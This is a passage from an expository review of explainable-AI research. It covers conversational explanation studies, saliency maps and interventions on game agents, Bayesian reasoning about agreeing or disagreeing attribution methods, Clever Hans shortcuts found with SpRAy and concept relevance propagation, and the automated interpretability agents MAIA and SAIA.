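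He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Consistent with this, people who felt they understood the model better also relied on it more when it was wrong. However, the experiment did not manipulate that feeling, and people who trust technology more might both feel they understand the model better and rely on it more. There is also little evidence on each person's over-reliance, because the model was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. The preregistration, in which the researchers set out their hypotheses in advance, did not include the GPT-4 group.

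According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding, but the hypothesis tests do not support this. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chatbots with buttons. A more objective measure compared the three features that most influenced a participant's decision with the model's ranking by Shapley values. On this measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than everyone else who saw explanations. However, it is a questionable test of understanding, since someone who knew exactly which features the model used but disagreed with it would score low.

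Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, made the model's faults easier to notice by training it on too little data. As a result, the model, which predicted hourly bicycle rentals, showed implausible patterns such as higher demand in strong winds. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and all 42 participants could see the curves. One group could use a chatbot based on a language model to help them read the curves, and the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals each time. They then made predictions for new cases without any help.

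Both groups predicted rentals more accurately than the model, with an average error of 99 rentals against the model's 121. The chatbot and list groups did not differ significantly in this error (101 and 98), or in the share of questions they answered correctly about how the model worked (50% and 47%) and where it went wrong (34% and 31%). Everyone received feedback and nobody worked without the chatbot or the list, so it is unclear whether either helped. Participants may have learned from the practice cases or used what they already knew about cycling.

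A study of 42 people is too small to support Kruschel and colleagues' expectation that a larger sample wouldn't change the result much. They base this on the small difference they found, but the reported statistics for the questions about how the model worked imply a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points worse with the chatbot to 15 points better. The participants also made only modest use of the available help, which limited how much the chatbot could do for them.

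Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested a chatbot that described the limits of one explanation before offering another, and its benefits were clearer. The experiments measured different things, so their effects are not directly comparable, but the content of the conversation may matter more than whether there is one. A chatbot that only makes explanations easier to get can leave people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

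## How can several explanations support or overturn a hypothesis about a model?

Explanations help people form hypotheses about a model, but testing a hypothesis takes evidence that could have contradicted it. If a heatmap of a husky in snow makes someone suspect that the classifier uses the background, looking at the same heatmap again doesn't test that hypothesis. A second explanation may provide some evidence, but changing the background and running the classifier again usually provides more.

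### From saliency maps to claims

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers to see how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, programs that use rewards to learn which actions to take. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support.

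Researchers can test a hypothesis about a game-playing agent by changing the game or by watching the agent play more games. Researchers who suspected that an agent had memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent passed it by. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear the ships. Other researchers, who thought that an agent steering a submarine had not learned to surface for oxygen, watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

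Some of the other claims are hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues can't see how anyone could show that an agent had not misunderstood something. A more specific version of the claim could be tested. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should not change what the agent does.

To make claims more specific, Atrey and colleagues recommend a template:

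{concepts} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}.

The template separates what the map shows from what the researcher infers. It also requires a behaviour that other people can look for.

### Three hypotheses about two games

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own with ToyBox, a set of Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state. Some saliency methods blur or cover pixels, which can produce screens that never occur in play. In ToyBox, researchers can instead move a brick or an enemy, which produces a screen that the game itself could draw.

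In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. Many people believe that agents learn to aim at tunnels, and one saliency map did highlight the tunnel. The hypothesis is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But it became weaker when they moved left and stronger when they moved right. Neither moving the ball and paddle left as well nor mirroring the screen restored the pattern. The highlighting therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

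This result undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent may still do so. Atrey and colleagues measured the highlighting, not where the ball went. Counting how often the ball enters tunnels in different places would test for aiming more directly.

The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so perhaps the agent had learned to use the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes made the agent play worse to some degree, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how, since it stayed nearly the same when the agent played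 very differently. The worse play doesn't prove that the agent used the score to guide its route either, because unfamiliar numbers might disrupt the network.

Changes in saliency and changes in reward were only weakly correlated, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant. But only one of their p-values is above 0.05, so all but one were significant, though this doesn't make the correlations any stronger.

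The last hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. It was based on the observation that enemies looked more salient when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues reported no correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of play, which slightly overstates their results. One enemy had a clear if weak correlation of −0.28, and in another type of saliency map, made by blurring parts of the screen, all five enemies had correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations in the main test shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, and only one of the five in the blur-based maps remained significant, at −0.13. Something else, such as where the enemies usually were at that stage of the game, may have produced the pattern that people noticed.

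### How much does a second explanation add?

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false).

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that the snow classifier relies on the background rather than the animal. A heatmap then highlights the background. Such a heatmap has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the new probability is

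(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.3) = 0.53.

What happens next depends on the second piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 |
| One explanation supports it | 0.53 |
| An independent second explanation of equal strength also supports it | 0.75 |
| The second explanation only repeats the first method's error | 0.53 |
| After the first explanation, an intervention succeeds | 0.95 |
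| After the first explanation, the intervention fails | 0.11 |

"Independent" here means that the two methods don't tend to go wrong on the same photographs. If the second method always highlights whatever the first one does, its agreement is certain whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.53. Most pairs of methods probably fall between these two cases. If the second heatmap agrees with the first 90% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 60% when it is false, agreement raises the probability to 0.63. If an independent explanation pointed to the animal instead, the probability would fall from 0.53 to 0.25, which is lower than it was before the first explanation.

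The intervention is to replace the snow with grass and see whether the label changes from "wolf" to "husky". The table assumes a 0.9 probability of this change if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, a ratio of 18. The ratio for a heatmap is 2.7, so it would take about three more independent explanations to match one successful intervention. A clumsy edit loses most of this advantage. If the edit also blurs the husky, the label might change 40% of the time even when the classifier relies on the animal, and a change would then raise the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.72.

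Different explanation methods can share errors. *Feature salience* (2026) examined how feature attribution methods respond to watermarks and changes in brightness. With a few exceptions, the methods gave lighter areas more importance and darker areas less. Whether the watermark was useful for the task explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance it received. Inverting the colour encoding reversed the effect for most methods, so adding a watermark lowered the importance score. Five heatmaps highlighting the same watermark may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

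### How often do explanations disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Disagreement meant a difference in the most important features, their order or their direction. Nearly all the interviewees thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

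Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations A and B have in common:

|top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k)| / k.

Suppose a loan model has three features. Explanation A ranks them as income (−), debt (+) and age (+), where a minus sign means the feature lowers the risk and a plus sign means it raises it. Explanation B ranks them as income (−), age (−) and debt (+). Different measures of agreement give very different results for these two explanations.

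| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Which features are in the top three | 1.00 |
| Sign agreement | Features and their directions | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Features and their positions | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features, positions and directions | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | The two orders as a whole | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Which of each two features ranks higher | 0.67 |

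The researchers compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, feature agreement (the share of top features that two methods have in common) was relatively high. But they compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists must share at least three, and two random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71. Rank correlation is more informative here, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods it was negative for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

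For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the parts they scored. When LIME and an approximate Shapley method scored the same large patches, their rank correlation was 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Both patch methods remove patches and fit a weighted sum to the results, so their high correlation may partly reflect shared errors.

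Explanations from the same type of method can also disagree. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. They covered parts of each image and measured how the predictions changed, varying the size and shape of the covered areas and what replaced them. Some of the resulting heatmaps contradicted one another. Choosing a replacement is especially difficult in radar images because their pixel values have a physical meaning. For example, calm water usually looks dark, so the network may treat a dark patch as water rather than as missing data.

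### Choosing the explanation that fits

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 graduate students, researchers and engineers and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. In about a third of cases, participants chose an explanation because they considered its method better in general, for instance because its paper was more recent or its theory more rigorous. In 32%, they chose one because it matched their intuition better.

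According to the paper's summary, 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements between explanations with arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and two proposed measuring the explanations' quality. Some of the rules of thumb, such as preferring a method with a well-grounded theory, are less arbitrary than others.

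Relying on intuition is risky because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Atrey and colleagues think that researchers' expectations strongly influence which objects they see in a saliency map and which behaviours they connect with them. In the illustrative example, someone who interprets almost any heatmap as support might do so 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 60% if it is false, so the heatmap should raise the hypothesis's probability from 0.30 to only 0.36. Trying several methods and keeping the one that fits gives even weaker evidence. With five independent methods, at least one would support a false hypothesis 83% of the time, so a supporting heatmap chosen this way should raise the probability to only 0.34.

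*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that someone with bad intentions could justify an unfair decision by picking the most convenient explanation. This kind of selection, whether or not it is deliberate, would be easier to detect if people stated their hypothesis, their methods and the result that would count against the hypothesis before looking at any explanation.

Two experiments suggest that the people who most need to check an AI's claims don't always do so. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less often (−0.29). One participant said they checked the system's claims because they distrusted it. The correlations are small and don't show that trust caused the difference.

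In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants made a decision alone, then saw an AI prediction, and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without making them more accurate. Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to accept a prediction that contradicted their own decision, with 42% lower odds for each extra point of confidence. Confidence gained from an explanation might have the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

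### Two correct answers to different questions

Explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, discuss a network that computes

f(x) = min(x, 1).

Suppose x is an applicant's income and f is a credit score that rises with income up to 1 and then stays flat. For an applicant with x = 2, the gradient is 0, because earning slightly more or less would not change the score. But compared with a baseline income of 0, the applicant's income raises the score by f(2) − f(0) = 1.

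Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients method gives the second answer. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. Here, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

| Question about the applicant | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would a slightly higher income change the score? | No, the gradient is 0 |
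| How much higher is the score than with no income? | 1 |
| How much higher is the score than with an income of 1.5? | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues consider the zero gradient a defect. They require that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. This makes sense for dividing credit for the score among features, but the gradient is still the right answer for an applicant wondering whether a small pay rise would help. It would be a mistake to treat the 0 as evidence that the model ignores income, or the 1 as evidence that earning more would help.

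Two attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output rises only when the second input is changed from its baseline value, and each input comes second in one of the two possible orders. Changing x₂ from 3 to 2.9 has no effect, but setting it to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of the two attributions is somewhat subjective.

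Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods, including LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simple linear one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they cover and how they measure error. Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the simple model can't reproduce the original everywhere, an explanation that fits well on one set of inputs must fit badly on some other set. One can therefore pick the best explanation only after deciding which inputs matter.

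Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend a series of checks before reporting that two methods disagree:

1. Make sure that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat missing features.
3. Measure how much of the difference comes from approximation, for instance by using many more samples.
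4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for it.

They go further and argue that a disagreement tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. That seems too strict. In the income example, the gradient times the income is 0, while the change from the baseline is 1. If the score were f(x) = x/2, both would be 1. The difference therefore shows that the score does not rise in a straight line between 0 and 2, even though the methods answer different questions. But drawing that conclusion requires knowing what each method computes.

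Researchers can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, with a setting to control how much. This may help if it makes the model simpler. After such training, though, agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the training makes agreement likely even when they are wrong.

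### What can any number of explanations rule out?

Even a faithful explanation of one model may not justify a hypothesis about other models trained on the same data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with identical predictions across 24 datasets. Models of the same type, such as two based on decision trees, had similar feature attributions, but models of different types often had substantially different ones. Two differing attributions can both be correct, because models that agree on the available data may behave differently elsewhere. If two features always rise and fall together, one model can use the first and another the second, and only changing one feature at a time will reveal the difference.

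Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation can show about a single model. They start with all the models a person considers possible. Seeing an output rules out the models that would have given a different output, and seeing an explanation rules out those that would have had a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if it reduces the combinations of outputs that the remaining models allow on new inputs.

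If the model could be any smooth function, neither a gradient nor a counterfactual is informative by this definition, because a function can have a given slope at one point and take almost any values elsewhere. Shapley values and anchors are also uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. Günther and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of explanations, so combining them does not solve the problem.

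An explanation of a model's behavior on one input can limit what the model does on nearby inputs if we also know something about the model. Suppose the output for one input is 0.40, the gradient is 0.2, and the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of input. If the input rises by 0.1, the output must then lie between 0.415 and 0.425. Without the limit on how fast the gradient changes, the new output could be anything.

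Interventions face the same difficulty, although Günther and colleagues do not make this comparison. Replacing the snow in one photograph shows how the classifier handles that edited photograph. If the classifier could be an arbitrarily complex function, even a thousand such tests would not determine how it handles the next photograph. Generalising from tests or explanations requires some assumption that the model behaves similarly on similar inputs. Interventions have the advantage of giving a definite result for the case tested, and testing varied photographs can show where the assumption fails.

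### Is it good to become less certain?

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, studied how several global explanations affect people who already use such tools. They interviewed seven people, including data scientists and doctoral students, about one of two models. One model predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and the other predicted the risk of death. Participants first saw the usual ranking of features by average absolute Shapley value, along with plots of the individual values. They then saw three more rankings based on the same values:

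- **Range:** the difference between a feature's highest and lowest values.
- **Typical range:** the same difference without the top and bottom 5% of cases.
- **Frequency in the top three:** how often the feature was among the three most important for a person.

In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by average but was among the top three features for only 20% of people, while hours worked, which had a much lower average, was among the top three for 34%.

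Participants became less sure that they understood the model. One said the new rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" on how important each feature was. Five of the seven looked for features whose position changed and used them to find insights or start debugging. After seeing the rankings, one participant explored the blood pressure data and found patients with a diastolic pressure below 20, which is implausibly low and suggested missing or mistyped values.

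Okeson and colleagues wanted to reduce people's confidence in the simple ranking, so they treat the greater uncertainty as a success. There is a good case for this view, since the simple ranking had led participants to describe the models in terms of a few features. The other rankings showed that some features mattered a great deal for a few people and very little for the rest. Doubt also led participants to inspect the data, where at least one found a likely error.

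But the study did not measure whether participants understood the model better or whether their new level of confidence was justified. Everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the change may have come from spending longer with the model. Some of the uncertainty was about the explanations rather than the model. One participant thought the four plots were "kind of equivalent" and did not know which to trust, although the plots answer different questions. Doubt of this kind calls for clearer labels rather than the further tests that doubt about the model would require.

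The rankings also made some people more confident for a weak reason. One participant became more certain that age was important because it ranked highly in several rankings. All four rankings summarise the same Shapley values, so any error in those values would affect them all. Their agreement shows that age's importance doesn't depend on the choice of summary, but it doesn't independently confirm that the model relies on age.

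Participants complained most about the time it took to compare the rankings. One said that people in industry are often too pressed for time to explore them. A tool could save time by showing the usual ranking and flagging only the features whose position changes a lot. To test whether the resulting doubt is useful, researchers could ask people to predict the model's output for new cases and rate their confidence. The extra rankings would help if people became less confident mainly about the predictions they got wrong.

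## What have several views revealed about image classifiers?

Two image classifiers can reach nearly the same test score by using very different evidence. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type that summarises the patterns in small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. For horses, the network had an average precision of 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5%. Average precision here measures how reliably a classifier ranks images with horses above images without them.

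The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the output and passes it backwards through the model, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each unit contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to it. The scores of all the pixels add up to the output.

The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. Some of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming their source. This suggested that the classifier was using the tag to recognise horses. To test this, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then added the tag to a picture of a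 sports car, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". Psychologists call this kind of success Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

People found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a whole dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which works as follows:

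1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class and shrink it to a 20 × 20 grid.
2. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it.
3. Use the links to find out how many separate groups there are.
4. Show the groups to a person, who looks for suspicious ones.

The third step uses the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the strength of the link between every two heatmaps and D contains the total strength of each heatmap's links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a link of strength 1 within each pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 connects the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero, but the large gap between the second and third still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for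 such gaps in the eigenvalues of a rescaled version of L.

The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. The raw photographs and the neural network's heatmaps did not divide this way, so the groups reflect how the Fisher vector classifier worked and not just how the photographs looked.

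Both classifiers did better on photographs with hurdles, which suggests that both were using them, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees instead. The network may do better on these photographs because they often show the horse from the front in mid-jump. Editing out the hurdles would test this hypothesis.

SpRAy also revealed a fault that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The neural network accepts only square images, so a program padded photographs to a square by copying the pixels at their edges. Photographs of aeroplanes in flight therefore usually had plain blue strips above and below, and one group of heatmaps highlighted these strips. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried other kinds of padding. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane", with random noise lowering it most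 and sky-blue strips least. On other photographs, sky-blue strips raised the score and noise lowered it. Padding above and below had more effect than padding at the sides. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by their bodies, but it also used plain, sky-like borders as evidence.

SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, so a tag that appeared in a different place in each image would be harder to find. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted the method to larger datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies it to handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red.

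### A heatmap for each concept

An ordinary heatmap adds together everything the network detects in one place. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate these contributions. Their method, CRP, works on channels, each of which looks for one pattern at every position in an image. It runs LRP backwards but lets relevance through only at the chosen channel:

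Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ,

where zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j, and δⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to the channel and 0 if it does not. The result is a local heatmap for that channel. CRP puts it next to example images from the dataset in which the same channel contributed most to a prediction. These images provide a global view of what the channel does.

For a photograph of a woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. CRP separated channels that the researchers named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots" after looking at the examples, and showed that the dotted plumage contributed most. Such names can be wrong, as with the prototype that seemed to show webbed feet but responded to the colour red.

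Achtibat and colleagues also examined a network that labelled a photograph "safe" (the kind with a lock). The heatmap highlighted a watermark across the middle of the photograph. Images that strongly activated the relevant channels suggested that the channels detected white strokes, while images in which the channels contributed most to a prediction showed written characters. The researchers then switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe, but that the network could still do so without it.

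They then searched for other classes that used one of these channels. The channel responded to similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops and can openers, but also to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. The hypothesis that it was a watermark channel was therefore too narrow, and removing it would also deprive the network of legitimate evidence.

In a user study, people recruited online judged whether a thick black border around an image had influenced a classifier's prediction. Achtibat and colleagues had trained one classifier that used the border and another that did not. Each of five groups of 25 people saw one type of explanation. The table shows three of the groups. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.

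| Explanation | Correct when the border had an influence | Correct when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| CRP heatmaps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, yet they were the most confident. The CRP group did best but rated its explanations the least clear. The study supports combining heatmaps with examples, but it does not show how much each contributed because no group saw the examples alone. Even with CRP, people said the border mattered in about 27% of the cases where it had no influence.

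### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Participants in that study knew about the border in advance, a hint that analysts usually lack. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on those signals. They tested three types of explanation: feature attributions, measures of how much a model uses a given concept, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction. None was effective when the user did not know what signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated a planted signal in models that did not use it.

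A heatmap can show that the background matters, but someone who has not thought of blur may conclude that the classifier is relying on the scenery. All three types of explanation can therefore fail to reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. Explanations can sometimes reveal an unsuspected shortcut, as in the aeroplane case, but the strips in that case were visible and always in the same place.

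*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some methods. It proposes a score for comparing how well types of explanation can reveal an unknown shortcut. The score may show that an explanation contains useful information, but a person still has to notice it.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated whether this accuracy came from shortcuts. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) summarises an audit of this kind, which combined explanation methods with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The audit found that systems with high scores often used unwanted shortcuts. *Detecting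 Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the patient's position as an example of a shortcut. Very ill patients may have to lie down for an X-ray, so a network can predict the diagnosis from position without using any sign of disease in the lungs.

Several views help because each leaves a different question unanswered. A saliency map might highlight the shoulders without showing what about them matters. A generated counterfactual image could make a healthy patient's X-ray resemble those of COVID-19 patients, and if the shoulders moved, that would suggest the classifier relies on their position. But the image generator may have picked up a difference between the two sets of X-rays that the classifier ignores. Editing only the shoulders and running the classifier again would test that. Testing the classifier on X-rays from other hospitals shows whether it stays accurate, but not why its accuracy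 falls if it does. It may also stay accurate because the same shortcut works at those hospitals.

A similar problem affects the detection of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A network that relies on the drain recognises patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* reports that performance on two large collections of X-rays fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. The fall is consistent with reliance on drains, but cases without drains may also be milder and harder to see. Erasing the drain from an image would test whether the network relies on it.

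### An agent that designs its own experiments

In all these cases, people proposed the hypotheses and chose the tests. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave both jobs to a program called MAIA. It runs on GPT-4V, a model from OpenAI that takes in text and images, and its main task is to describe what activates a single neuron in an image model. It typically works like this:

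1. MAIA retrieves the 15 photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. It writes several hypotheses about what they have in common.
3. It writes a short program that creates or edits images to test the hypotheses. For example, it may generate a pet and a child who both wear a bow tie, or replace a bow tie with a plain shirt.
4. It measures the neuron's activation, revises its hypotheses and repeats the process until it is confident enough to give a description.

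To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can also prompt a second copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the earlier experiments, to describe what a set of images has in common.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three networks. Eight human experts used the same tools to describe a quarter of these neurons. Two earlier methods, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, described neurons without running experiments. To score a description, a language model used it to choose prompts for images that should or should not activate the neuron, and another model generated the images. The first two rows of the table give the difference in average activation between the two sets of images. For the other rows, people read a description and chose which of four sets of photographs activated the neuron, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

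| Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| Activation difference, CLIP | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| Correct choices, ResNet-152 | 66.0% | – | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| Correct choices, CLIP | 57.2% | – | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| Correct choices, DINO | 48.0% | – | 67.4% | 81.2% |

MAIA clearly beat MILAN, but on ResNet-152 and CLIP it performed about as well as CLIP-Dissect, or very slightly better after adjusting for each neuron's usual range. On DINO, the third network, it clearly beat both methods. MAIA's experiments therefore did not always produce better descriptions than a good method that runs no experiments. Combining views did help MAIA, which performed worse on average when either the real photographs or the generated images were removed.

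The researchers also made 85 artificial neurons that responded to known concepts, such as "stripes" or "trains or instruments". Human judges thought MAIA's description was closer to the truth than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and closer than a human expert's in 53%.

A more practical test used a classifier of four dog breeds. Each breed usually appeared against a particular background in the training images, but these pairings changed in the test images. MAIA examined 50 neurons and used its descriptions of them to choose 22 that seemed to respond to one breed whatever the background. A simple classifier trained on these neurons was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original classifier and 75.7% for one that used 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method.

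Rott Shaham and colleagues record several kinds of failure. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much, and the image generator could add a flag when prompted for a flagpole without one. MAIA also drew conclusions from too few images. Once, a single underwater picture activated a neuron more than any of the photographs had, and MAIA gave a description that was too specific without testing any others. MAIA is instructed to revise its hypotheses only when activation is higher than before, which may encourage this mistake. An image that unexpectedly fails to activate the neuron is often more useful evidence.

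### Testing the answer before accepting it

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a successor that addresses this weakness. SAIA looks for features that an image model relies on to recognise an object. After it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for ten images that should get a high score if the conclusion is right and ten that should get a low one. All twenty show the object, but only the first ten have the feature. If the two sets' average scores are too close, SAIA looks for what went wrong and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds, and the maximum of ten rounds costs about $3.

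Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted weaknesses, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from the beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than MAIA's did, and they improved from round to round. Some of that improvement is expected because the measure closely resembles the check SAIA uses to revise its answers. But SAIA also beat the best of ten separate MAIA-style attempts, chosen by the same measure, so revision seems to help more than extra attempts alone. SAIA's advantage was smaller when another language model compared descriptions with the planted weakness. That model preferred SAIA's descriptions about 60% of the time.

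SAIA and MAIA differed most on ten further models that each depended on two features. Five required both features, for example that a bench be wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both features in four of these five models, and MAIA in none. In the other five models, either feature was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. Li and colleagues think SAIA probably stops once it has found one feature that works. Its test would often let it stop there, since wooden benches score highly even if benches on a beach do too.

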